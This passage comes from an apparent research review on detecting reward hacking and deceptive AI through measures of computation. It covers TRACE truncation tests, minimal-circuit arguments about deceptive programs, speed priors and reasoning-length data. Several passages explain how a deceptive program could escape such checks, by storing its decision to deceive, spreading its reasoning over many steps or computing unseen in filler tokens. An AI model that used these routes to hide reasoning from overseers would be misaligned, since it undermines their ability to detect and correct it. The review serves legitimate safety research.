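| Logic puzzles with multiple-choice answers | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Code | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Mathematics, early in training | At most 53 | At most 43 | 67 to 77 |

TRACE again did better than the monitor, and its score for code was about the same as before. Its mathematics score was very different from the original, which was near 1.0, probably because the two studies tested different stages of training. Wang and colleagues began their evaluation once the hacking model was earning more reward than the honest one, while Wang, Pham and colleagues looked at the period before hacking took over. A developer would most want a warning in that earlier period, when there is still time to stop the training run. Wang, Pham and colleagues also used TRACE to select clean responses from a partly trained model. Only 71% of the mathematics responses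 it selected passed the counterfactual test, compared with 88% for their own method.

A more basic criticism is that TRACE cuts the chain of thought but leaves the prompt in place. If the prompt contains the answer, a model forced to answer early can copy it, whatever the chain says. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, tested this with 1,000 primary-school word problems and a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. They didn't train the model to hack. They gave it each problem once on its own and once with a private note containing the correct answer, which it was told to use while writing as if it had derived the answer itself.

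They then cut the explanations at five points, starting at 10%, so the highest possible score was 0.90. They ran the test twice on the explanations written with the note, once with the note still in the prompt and once without it.

| Explanation written | Prompt at the forced answer | Correct at the 10% cut | Median TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Without the note | 11.3% | 0.375 |
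| With the note | With the note | 99.7% | 0.900 |
| With the note | Without the note | 12.6% | 0.375 |

The large gap that TRACE depends on appeared again, but it disappeared when the researchers hid the note. With the note visible and no explanation, the model answered correctly 99.8% of the time. The early answers therefore came almost entirely from the prompt.

This doesn't refute the main experiment of Wang and colleagues. The honest models in that experiment also had access to the leaked answer when they had to answer early, and they still scored low. So a visible answer raises the score only if the model is inclined to use it, and someone looking for loopholes wants to detect that inclination.

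The result weakens the claim that TRACE can tell which individual responses are hacked. Shen and colleagues also gave the model notes with a wrong answer, which was the correct answer plus one. The model got 387 of the 1,000 problems wrong, giving the note's answer on 272 of them. It answered the other 613 correctly despite the note, and under the labelling rule of Wang and colleagues these would count as honest. But with the correct note visible, 884 responses earned the highest possible TRACE score. At least 497 of these must be on problems the model could answer correctly despite a misleading note, so a detector that flagged every top score would be wrong about more than half of them.

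Shen and colleagues tested one small model on easy problems and instructed it to use the note. A model trained by reinforcement learning to copy almost every time would produce fewer of these false alarms. Still, the experiment shows that a score can be high because the answer was available to the model, even if the response didn't depend on it.

*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) removes another of TRACE's requirements, access to the scorer. Like Lanham and colleagues, it compares each early answer with the model's own final answer, and it measures how soon the model commits to that answer. It reports that this measure distinguishes responses with a hint from responses without one on the same type of word problem. But the hint stays in the prompt during the test, so Shen and colleagues' criticism probably applies here too.

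### Where the method doesn't apply

Wang and colleagues planted every loophole in their experiments, and they accept that real ones are likely to be subtler and more varied. They also point out that their "else" loophole produced programs that made little sense, which helped the monitors. They argue that a measure of effort should complement other defences. For loopholes that take several steps to exploit, they suggest asking the model to wrap up its reasoning at each cut, rather than demanding an answer, and treating a quick finish as a warning sign. They haven't tested this variation. It would matter most when exploiting a loophole takes as much reasoning as doing the task, because the premise is weakest there and the original test would find no early answer.

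TRACE also needs tasks that the model can't solve without reasoning. On the easiest science questions in the study by Lanham and colleagues, the model was right 96% of the time with or without a chain of thought. An honest response to such a question earns its reward wherever the chain of thought is cut off, so it gets nearly the highest possible score. More capable models will solve more tasks without reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) similarly suggested that larger models may change their answers less in the original early-answering test because the relevant knowledge is already in their parameters.

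On multiple-choice questions, a model can also guess. With five options, a random guess earns the reward a fifth of the time at every cut, so a model that only guesses gets an area of about 0.2. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on such questions relied less on their chains of thought, probably because they were guessing. They say they designed TRACE for tasks where a model has to explore before it can answer. The logic puzzles in the later comparison, where TRACE scored about 60%, do not fit that description.

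The method works by cutting short a written chain of thought, so in its present form it couldn't examine models that reason in numbers instead of words. Wang and colleagues left open whether it would still work if it were used in training. They expect that a model penalised for a high score would learn to hack only after a complete chain of thought.

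## The case that computation is no dependable sign

Colognese's argument and TRACE both work only if misbehaviour changes how much a program computes or how much of its reasoning it needs. Sceptics describe programs in which misbehaviour changes neither by a reliable amount.

### Minimal circuits

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed a simple version of the problem in *Open question* (2018). He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his word for a program that has its own aims and does good work only because doing so serves those aims.

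A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which turns one or two bits into a single bit. The network has no loops, so a signal passes through it once. A minimal circuit has the fewest gates of any circuit that reaches a given level of performance. If a minimal circuit can be deceptive, using as little computation as possible doesn't guarantee honesty.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task couldn't contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well before it predicts anything, and a smaller circuit could "just skip straight to the answer 'yes'". This would save gates and remove any chance of a different answer. He also reasoned that the daemon has to solve the problem somewhere, so it must already contain a smaller circuit that does so.

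He didn't think this was a proof. The deceptive and useful parts of a circuit may be tangled together, and in an extreme case the circuit could be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could extract a smaller one. This doesn't refute Colognese, whose argument only requires that the honest twin exist. But an evaluator who wanted to use the twin as a baseline might have no practical way to build it.

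### Joining the tasks

Hubinger worked on the question at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), he argued that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be deceptive. He uses "deceptive" loosely to describe a program that does well in training but later fails in a harmful way.

His argument starts with tasks in which the program itself has to learn. Suppose each task is to label a new photograph, given a few hundred labelled ones, and the categories differ from task to task. A good program might search for a policy (a rule for choosing what to do in each situation) that fits the examples, and then run that policy. Researchers call this meta-learning.

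The alternative to a learning procedure is a lookup table that stores the right answers for every task. Hubinger expects the table to be smaller than the learning procedure only until there are enough tasks. If the table needs 100 gates per task and the learning procedure needs 5 million in total, the table is smaller when there are fewer than 50,000 tasks.

Now suppose that on one of the tasks, the search finds and runs a deceptive policy. Write V(π, T) for the total reward that a circuit π can expect on task T, and let π₁ be the smallest circuit that satisfies

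average of V(π, T) over all the tasks ≥ B

where B is the pass mark. Hubinger joins all the tasks into one large task, T*. Each run of T* picks one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and stays within it until the end. The expected reward on the joined task is therefore the average of the expected rewards on the originals:

V(π, T*) = average of V(π, T) over all the tasks

For example, a circuit with expected scores of 90, 80 and 40 on three tasks can have an expected score of 70 on the joined task. So the same circuits reach the pass mark as before, and the smallest of them is still π₁. π₁ runs the deceptive policy whenever T* picks the bad task, so there is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

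An evaluator who looked for excess computation in this circuit would find none, because every smaller circuit fails the task. Carauleanu points out that the argument also covers tasks that a program could solve honestly. The result would be trivial if it covered only bad tasks that require deception, as poker requires bluffing.

### Why a fast search can find a slow policy

If the whole circuit is minimal, it may seem odd that the policy it runs isn't. The reason is that finding a better policy also takes computation. This is easier to see with time than with gates. Suppose a program tests candidate policies one after another, at 1,000 steps each, and two of them are good enough:

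| | Policy found first | Fastest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the search order | 50th | 9,000th |
| Steps spent searching | 50,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Steps to run the policy once | 300 | 100 |
| Total steps | 50,300 | 9,000,100 |

The program that stops at the 50th candidate is far quicker in total, although its policy takes three times as long to run. The longer search would save time overall only if the program ran the policy more than about 45,000 times after each search.

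Policies that are easy to find aren't necessarily deceptive. Hubinger worries about them because a quick search will tend to find policies with short descriptions. On a hard enough task, he expects the shortest successful program to be a general-purpose planner with a very simple objective. Most simple objectives aren't what the developers wanted, but training may still select a planner with the wrong objective if it performs well. He acknowledges that this account of simple programs doesn't apply straightforwardly to real machine learning systems. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training, also doubts that a simple objective makes a program much shorter. A capable program already has to represent what its trainers want, so pointing to that as its goal should take little extra description.

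### Objections to the reduction

One reader noticed that Hubinger's proof uses no property of deception, so every step still works if "deceptive" is replaced with "sometimes prints the word banana". The proof doesn't use the search either, and needs only a set of tasks whose minimal circuit has the property on at least one of them. The reader added that the converse is trivial, since a single task is also a set of tasks, so asking whether such a set exists is equivalent to asking whether such a single task exists.

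Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it. He replied that the story about search was meant to explain why anyone should believe the assumptions. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the proof itself adds little. Whether minimal circuits can be deceptive depends on whether any of them contain a search that returns a deceptive policy, and the proof assumes that some do.

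Another reader doubted that the fastest program would search at all. People train networks to recognise images because nobody knows how to write the program directly, but the fastest possible program isn't limited by what people know. If it has no computation to spare for deception, it should have none for search either. It could instead contain the right policies from the start, with a few tests to identify the task. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* also expresses doubt about the proof, because it is unclear why a search nested inside another would find something that the outer search couldn't have found with a little more effort.

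Hubinger replied that some families of tasks are too large for this, such as finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, which has a single valley. There are so many of these functions that it is hard to see how a program could beat gradient descent, which moves downhill a step at a time. The example is relevant because fitting a simple classifier to data is often a problem of this type, but a classifier that simple has no room for secret aims. The example makes it plausible that a fast program would learn, but it doesn't show that the program would find a policy capable of deception. The reader still expected good rules of thumb to beat a general search.

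Part of this disagreement came from two meanings of "fast". One counts every gate in a circuit, so each entry in a stored table adds to the total. The other measures running time on an ordinary computer, where a program can store a huge table and read only the entry it needs. Christiano made this distinction in the discussion of Carauleanu's essay, and basically agreed that a table is always faster than meta-learning if a program can freely choose which parts of itself to use.

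Hubinger's argument is more convincing when speed means the number of gates than when it means running time. Colognese's average-case prior counts the computation a program uses, so the argument is weaker against it. But the program this prior favours on a fixed set of training tasks may be a table of memorised answers rather than the honest program Colognese hoped for.

How often training would produce an inner search is also uncertain. Hubinger cites Ortega and colleagues, who argued in a 2019 paper that meta-learning can arise in a model with limited capacity even if nobody sets it learning tasks. Another reader objected that their proof concerned the source of the training data, not searches inside the trained model. Hubinger agreed about the proof but maintained that their broader point supports his concern.

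If his assumptions hold, Hubinger has a counterexample to the claim that the smallest program is never deceptive. He hasn't shown that small programs are usually deceptive, or that they are deceptive more often than large ones. He concludes that a penalty on computation can't be the whole solution but may be part of it. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he says that a stronger preference for speed would probably increase safety on balance, though it might reduce performance.

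### Passing the preference on

The counterexample would fail if a preference for small or fast programs also governed the searches inside those programs. Hubinger calls the problem of ensuring this "forwarding the guarantee". A solution would be a preference such that the search that best satisfies it applies the same preference to its own candidates. He later noted that a simplicity prior has a similar problem, since the simplest search procedure might not use the same standard of simplicity as the process that selected it.

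Carauleanu suggested that a time penalty in training might restrain both the inner search and the policies it finds. The earlier example shows why this might not be enough. The policy accounts for 300 of the 50,300 steps, or 0.6%. Replacing it with the fastest policy would save 200 steps, fewer than it takes to test one more candidate. A penalty on total steps therefore puts strong pressure on the search and very little on the policy.

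*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes several unsuccessful attempts to solve the problem. One used a simple model of search called dovetailing. In each round, the search starts the next program from a list ordered from shortest to longest, then runs every program started so far for a set number of steps. It returns the first program that solves the task. Fewer steps per round give long, fast programs a better chance, while more steps favour short programs, even if they are slow.

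Suppose the 10th program on the list solves the task in 1,000 steps and the 500th solves it in 20. At one step per round, the 500th program finishes first, in round 519, while the 10th would finish in round 1,009. At three steps per round, the 10th program finishes first, in round 343, while the 500th would finish in round 506. A small change in the search switches the result from the fast program to the slow one. The hope was to find a setting at which selecting for a fast search would also select for fast results, but according to the review, the model's behaviour was too discontinuous to yield one.

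Another attempt restricted circuits to trees, in which each gate's output can go to only one place. The parts of a tree can't share work, so if any part were bigger than its own task required, a smaller replacement would shrink the whole circuit. The preference for small circuits therefore seems to apply to each part as well. But a tree has to repeat any work that several parts need. In long addition, for instance, a carried digit affects all the digits to its left, and a tree would have to recompute it for each of them. According to the review, such circuits are too limited to generalise or to solve interesting problems.

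A third proposal would give the program an extra output to signal that it was about to search for an algorithm instead of answering directly. Developers could then apply the speed preference to the last algorithm in the chain of searches. This assumes that tasks divide neatly into smaller ones. The review also warns that each level of search may narrow the choice for the next, until no fast algorithm is left to find.

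### Stored conclusions

Even without an inner search, a deceptive program may need very little extra reasoning if it saves its conclusions, as Hubinger pointed out. How much this weakens the case for computation as a sign depends on what the program stores and where.

Carlsmith notes that a program could store the conclusion "do well in training" in its parameters and act on it directly, without going back over the reasons for it. Its reasoning on an ordinary task might then look the same as that of a program whose goal was simply to do well.

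According to Carlsmith, however, a conclusion stored in the parameters may take up the same sort of space that an honest program uses to represent its goal. The more of its reasoning a deceptive program stores, the longer its description becomes, and a short description was supposed to be its advantage. Training might also keep the conclusion, since it produces good behaviour, and discard the aims that led to it. The program would then try to do well in training for its own sake and would no longer be deceptive. An evaluator who measured computation would probably see no change, because the program had already stopped using those aims on most tasks.

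Other reasoning is harder to store. A program that intends to escape human control has to judge whether now is a good moment, which depends on its present circumstances. Carlsmith therefore expects the program to repeat this check, although it needs to make the decision to do well in training only once. So storage removes most of the trace of the decision to deceive, but checking for an opportunity still leaves some trace.

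A program may also have a memory outside its parameters, such as a file of notes that it can read on later tasks. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* describes such a memory as even worse for a speed prior than ordinary memorisation. Carlsmith thinks that a note starts to resemble a stored parameter, although he says there may be important differences. One is that training adjusts the parameters directly but needn't adjust the notes. A conclusion in the notes might therefore avoid the penalties on both running time and description length.

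An evaluator would also struggle to observe the program reaching its conclusion. If the program did all the reasoning on one task out of a million, a random sample of 1,000 tasks would have one chance in 1,000 of including that task.

According to the April essay, a speed prior may not work on such a program, because its whole training amounts to one long episode. One reader replied that developers could still limit the program's computing time for each move in a game or each word it predicts. This would give speed a clear meaning again, but the program could still spread its reasoning over many moves or words. If it can record its progress, it could complete a 1,000-step deduction over 1,000 moves by using one spare step in each.

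### Memorised answers

A program may use very little computation because it does the task efficiently, or because it has memorised the answers, like the giant table that an extreme speed prior favours.

Running time is a poor guide to the size of the table. A program can find an entry in a sorted list of a million with about 20 comparisons, and in a list of a billion with about 30. Other ways of organising the table can be faster still, although Christiano points out that the program must at least read the question and write out the answer. A table isn't always the quickest method. One reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* noted that a program can tell whether a number is odd by looking only at its last binary digit. Hubinger replied that he had harder tasks in mind.

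Memorising isn't always misbehaviour. It is fine for a program to store multiplication tables, but a program that stores the leaked answers to a test gets its score without doing the intended task. Both programs may do the same thing when they run, which is to find an entry and print it. An evaluator who looks for extra computation would then miss the program with the leaked answers, and looking for low computation instead would also flag the one with the multiplication tables.

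Most useful programs probably combine stored answers with calculation. Gwern, a commenter on Carauleanu's essay, gives the example of chess endgames, positions with only a few pieces left. Complete tables of the best moves can take petabytes of storage, while a program that calculates them from the rules takes only kilobytes. A program under pressure to save both space and time would probably store the most common endgames and calculate the others as needed.

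A program that looks up some positions and works out others would use very different amounts of computation on positions that look equally difficult. Suppose it needs 20 steps to look up a stored position and 2 million to work out a new one. It plays honestly in both cases, but the second takes 100,000 times as much computation. If it also spent 1,000 steps on something its developers didn't want, those steps would stand out against the lookup but add only 0.05% to the calculation. An evaluator couldn't choose the right baseline without knowing which positions the program had stored.

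## Does computation rise with performance?

If computation is proportional to performance, as Colognese assumes, an evaluator could use a program's score to calculate a baseline for its computation. Most published measurements test other claims, such as that a model writes more on harder problems, which can be true even if Colognese's assumption is false.

### Programs, tasks and attempts

The assumption is about different programs doing the same tasks. It implies that a program with twice the score used twice the computation. Researchers can also give one program different tasks, to see whether it computes more on hard problems than on easy ones. Or they can run one program on the same problem many times, to see whether successful attempts are longer or shorter than failed ones.

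The answers can point in opposite directions. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem ten times each, with these invented results:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Failed attempts | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, averaging 1,000 tokens | 2, averaging 2,000 tokens | 1,200 tokens |
| Hard | 3, averaging 4,000 tokens | 7, averaging 6,000 tokens | 5,400 tokens |

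Computation rises with difficulty, since the hard problem takes 4.5 times as many tokens as the easy one. Within each problem, however, successful attempts use less computation than failed ones. Failures average twice as many tokens as successes on the easy problem and 1.5 times as many on the hard one. Pooling all 20 attempts exaggerates this gap to a ratio of 2.8, with about 5,100 tokens per failure and 1,800 per success, because most of the failures were on the hard problem.

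We can't infer anything about other programs from either pattern. A second model could write half as much in every cell of the table and succeed just as often. It would show the same two patterns and get the same score with half the computation.

### Across programs

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, gave four open reasoning models 90 competition mathematics problems and sampled 20 answers to each. The last column below divides accuracy by tokens to give the constant k. Colognese's assumption holds only if k is the same for every program.

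| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Points per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 11,218 | 55.5% | 4.9 |
| LN-Super-49B | 12,270 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 14,685 | 68.9% | 4.7 |
| R1-670B | 18,954 | 78.2% | 4.1 |

The models that wrote the most were also the most accurate, which is encouraging, but a value of k taken from one model can give a misleading baseline for another. If an evaluator used k from R1-32B to calculate a baseline for LN-Super-49B, it would be about 9,600 tokens. LN-Super-49B wrote 27% more than that, though nothing suggests that it was misbehaving. It was less accurate for the amount it wrote. The models also differ in size, so a token doesn't represent the same amount of arithmetic in each.

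Other comparisons give much less support to the assumption that computation rises with performance. In the *OckBench* results, GPT-5.4 scored about 26 points per thousand tokens and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about one. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* tested models on home videos of children. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the most reasoning tokens but was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro (85.6% against 89.6%).

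A fairer test would compare programs of the same size that differ only in what they learned, and Hassid and colleagues ran something close to this. They had QwQ-32B write ten solutions to each of 1,000 problems, then made one training set from the shortest solution to each problem, one from the longest and one from a solution picked at random. They trained a copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each set and tested all three on the competition problems.

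| Training solutions | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 16,706 | 57.9% |
| Random | 17,729 | 56.3% |
| Longest | 18,094 | 56.0% |

The model that computed least performed best, whereas it would have performed worst if computation were proportional to performance. The differences are small, so I wouldn't conclude that less computation is generally better.

There is good evidence that some reasoning is better than none. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, compared people and a wide range of models on a task that required gathering uncertain evidence and then making a decision. Extended reasoning was the main feature that distinguished the strong models. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning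 on, the models were better at choosing the right components for a simulation, and their output rose from a few dozen tokens to a few thousand.

Even here, performance can't keep rising in proportion to computation, because no score can exceed 100%. Qwen3.5 27B, one of the models in the mechanics study, generated 21 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Its success rate could have risen in proportion only if it had started below 5%.

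### Across tasks

There is better evidence that a given model computes more on harder tasks. Hassid and colleagues divided the competition problems into three groups by how often each model solved them. The models wrote up to 2.9 times as much on the hardest group as on the easiest.

This is partly circular. A problem counts as hard if the model often fails it, and failed attempts tend to be long, so the hard group would have a high average even if difficulty had no other effect. Looking only at correct answers removes most of this problem:

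| Model | Correct, easy problems | Correct, hard problems | Incorrect, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 5,300 tokens | 12,400 tokens | 16,800 tokens |
| R1-32B | 4,900 tokens | 14,400 tokens | 15,800 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 8,400 tokens | 19,100 tokens | 22,800 tokens |
| R1-670B | 13,000 tokens | 23,000 tokens | 31,700 tokens |

When the models succeeded, they still wrote between 1.8 and 2.9 times as much on the hard problems.

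Models probably need some of the extra reasoning they write on hard problems. *Think Fast* (2026) compared the number of reasoning tokens that models used on questions with how often models could answer those questions without any written reasoning. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the rank correlation was about −0.7 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation), so questions that took more reasoning tokens tended to be harder to answer without written reasoning.

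#### Human response times

Another way to avoid the circularity is to measure a problem's difficulty by how long people take to solve it. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues at MIT compared the length of a model's chain of thought with the time people took on the same problems. The final study, published in November 2025, covered seven types of problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models. Visual puzzles from the ARC challenge were the most demanding. In these, the solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another and apply the same change to a new grid.

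The main figures in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) are for the model DeepSeek-R1. Within a type of problem, the correlation between reasoning tokens and human response times averaged 0.57, so token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in human times from one problem to the next. The correlation between types was 0.97, but it is based on only seven averages.

Several researchers objected. Hu and Wang report that Vankov and colleagues found that changing the reasoning-effort setting of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long chains of thought for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. Vankov and colleagues concluded that the length of a chain of thought may reflect learned wordiness rather than an adjustment to how much work the problem needs.

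Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings on six of the original types of problem. The setting barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic, so varying it is a poor test of whether writing more helps. At every setting, the models still wrote more on the problems that took people longer, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91 within a type. Hu and Wang also compared pairs of arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as whether they involved two numbers or three. The models used more tokens on the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. A habit of wordiness could produce this only if it tracked quite fine differences in difficulty, and the amount written would then be about as useful for setting a baseline whether or not it came from habit.

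Question length might also explain the relation between human response time and reasoning tokens, since people take longer to read a long question and a model may write more in response to it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.669 between question length and human response time. For GPT-OSS-120B, this relation between response time and reasoning tokens remained highly significant after controlling for length.

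#### Where the pattern breaks

The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested people and models on 50 items built from invented words. One model, o4-mini, wrote more on the items that took people longer, but models did not generally do this.

Models can also write less on a harder problem. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result. The second task includes the first, so it should take at least as much work. The benchmark began with 40 tasks and the researchers didn't test proprietary models, so it's hard to say how common this is.

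For AI agents, which work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results, the number of steps is an even weaker guide to difficulty. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) distinguishes the depth of a task from the total work it requires. With total work held constant, success rates fell as depth increased (rank correlation −0.31 over 105 tasks). Once depth was known, the number of turns an agent took didn't help predict difficulty. This fits the distinction between serial and parallel computation, since a task with many independent parts can be long without being hard.

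Training also affects how closely the length of a chain of thought follows difficulty. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned to reason by imitating larger models' chains of thought. The small models still wrote long chains, but the average correlation between chain length and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a relation measured on one model holds for a model trained to imitate it.

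### Across attempts

When one model attempts the same problem repeatedly, the longer attempts are usually the worse ones. Hassid and colleagues picked the shortest, the longest and a random attempt from the 20 they had sampled for each problem:

| Model | Shortest attempt correct | Random attempt correct | Longest attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
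| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest attempt did worse than a random one for every model on every test, including a set of graduate-level science questions. The shortest attempt did better than a random one, with a few exceptions. These figures leave out attempts that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens before the model finished reasoning. Including them would probably have made the long attempts look even worse.

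*ShorterBetter* (2025) also found that wrong answers were longer, in two small models tested on 150 mathematics problems. On problems that a model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, the wrong attempts averaged 5,541 more tokens for one model and 5,910 more for the other. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that this tendency is stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked examples. But *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that correct answers were also shorter in models trained without reinforcement learning, so it isn't the only cause.

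*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) examines both patterns in de Varda and colleagues' data. On the visual puzzles, models wrote more on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But on any given puzzle, the models' successful chains of thought were about a fifth shorter than their failed ones, whereas people took longer when they succeeded. One explanation is that some people gave up early on puzzles they couldn't do, while the models kept writing. The failed chains also contained more phrases like "wait" and "hmm" than successful chains of the same length.

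The data included only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so this analysis compares different models on the same puzzle. It is therefore weaker evidence about repeated attempts than the 20 samples per problem that Hassid and colleagues used. On a third type of problem, about logical relations, successful attempts were longer when Han-yu Wang analysed the models alone, but shorter when he analysed them together with people. Both results are weak evidence because each model made only five to eight errors on these problems.

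#### Does longer reasoning cause the errors?

In these results, longer reasoning may accompany lower accuracy without causing it. When someone looks for their keys, every extra minute improves the chance of finding them, but the longest searches are the most likely to fail, because people stop when they find the keys. A model that stops when it reaches a convincing answer would show the same pattern.

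*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) cut chains of thought at various points and had the models answer from there. Accuracy rose as more of the chain was kept. This suggests that computation can help within an attempt, even though longer attempts fail more often.

Extra reasoning also seems to do harm in some cases. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gema and colleagues, who identified a range of tasks on which accuracy falls systematically as reasoning gets longer, particularly when the task contains distractions. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that very short and very long answers to the same question both did worse than those in between.

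Han-yu Wang proposes separating these explanations by randomly assigning different token limits to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and measuring how accuracy changes. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, the long failures would just be a side effect of a strategy that works on average. If it levelled off while the chains kept growing, the extra tokens would be mostly wasted.

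### The deep-thinking ratio

All of these results measure computation by counting tokens, which assumes every token takes the same amount of work. Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of each pass through the network matters.

A language model ends each pass by converting its internal state into a probability for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues apply that same conversion to the state after each earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. They then measure how far each early prediction is from the final one. If p is the prediction at an intermediate layer and q is the prediction at the last layer, the distance is

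D = H((p + q) / 2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. This is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they diverge.

A token settles at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less. If that layer falls in roughly the last 15% of the network, Chen and colleagues call it a deep-thinking token. In a network with ten layers, this means settling at layer 9 or 10. With invented distances, two tokens might look like this:

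| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | Layer 2 |
| "13" | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0 | Layer 9 |

Only "13" counts as a deep-thinking token. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a response's tokens that settle late, so a 400-token response with 76 such tokens has a ratio of 19%.

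Chen and colleagues tested this on eight model variants (two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings each, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and a Qwen3 model) with four sets of mathematics and science questions. They sampled 25 responses to each question, sorted them into five groups by deep-thinking ratio, and calculated the correlation between a group's ratio and its accuracy. They did the same for token count and for several measures of the model's confidence.

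| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Best confidence measure | 0.605 |
| Token count | −0.594 |

The ratio correlated positively with performance in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and test, while token count correlated negatively in 29. The three exceptions for token count all came from GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest effort setting, which makes sense if a model that writes very little benefits from writing more.

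These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on five points, so one unusual group can change it a lot. Chen and colleagues also describe grouping responses without separating them by question. The group with the longest responses may therefore contain most of the hard questions, which would lower the correlation for token count even if length made no difference within any single question.

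A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same question. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting, this gave 94.7% accuracy on one set of competition problems, compared with 87.3% when they kept the shortest half and 92.7% when they kept all 48. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response, so they could stop generating the other half early and save about half the computation. The ratio evidently gives some information about which responses will be correct.

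#### Why the ratio doesn't rescue the assumption

The deep-thinking ratio is an average per token, whereas Colognese's assumption concerns total computation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B gave a wrong answer to a geometry problem after 27,724 tokens, with a ratio of 13.9%, and a right answer after 3,725 tokens, with a ratio of 19.0%. The right answer had the higher ratio, but the wrong one contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, over five times the right one's 710 or so, and so took more total work by this measure.

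The ratio also fails as a way to compare programs. Chen and colleagues found that raising the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B increased its accuracy but lowered its ratio. They suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens and needs less revision for each one, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings. A program with a low ratio could be doing little work or just working in smaller steps.

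Late settling may not measure effort at all. In one response that Chen and colleagues examined, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers and whatever followed a plus or equals sign settled late. A response with more equations and less ordinary text would then have a higher ratio, however much reasoning went into it. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) shows that this sort of confusion does happen, since the mix of tokens explained many apparent differences in how models use their depth on different texts. In the cases rated as having a medium or high risk of this confusion, leaving out whitespace reversed every positive overall effect. A good check on the deep-thinking ratio would compare only tokens of the same type.

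The correlation also depends heavily on the choice of distance. On one test, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a closely related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, changed the correlation with accuracy from 0.869 to −0.698. Chen and colleagues argue that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is unstable when early predictions are spread over many tokens, which is plausible. Still, an evaluator would want a measure of effort to be less sensitive to the choice of distance.

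### Computation that the text doesn't reveal

A model could also do useful computation while processing tokens that carry no meaning. *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (2024) proposed adding blank tokens to a text to give a model more time to compute before answering. Its first trial inserted a fixed number after every word, in the hope that models would eventually set the number themselves. The proposal was mainly for recurrent networks, an older design that carries an internal state from each token to the next.

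In a transformer, blank or filler tokens can help only with some kinds of work. Each one gets its own pass through the layers, and later tokens can use the results. Suppose a model must decide whether any three numbers in a list of 20 add up to zero. There are 1,140 possible triples, each of which can be checked independently. In principle, the model could divide the checks among a row of dots and combine the results at the end, and none of the checks would appear in the output.

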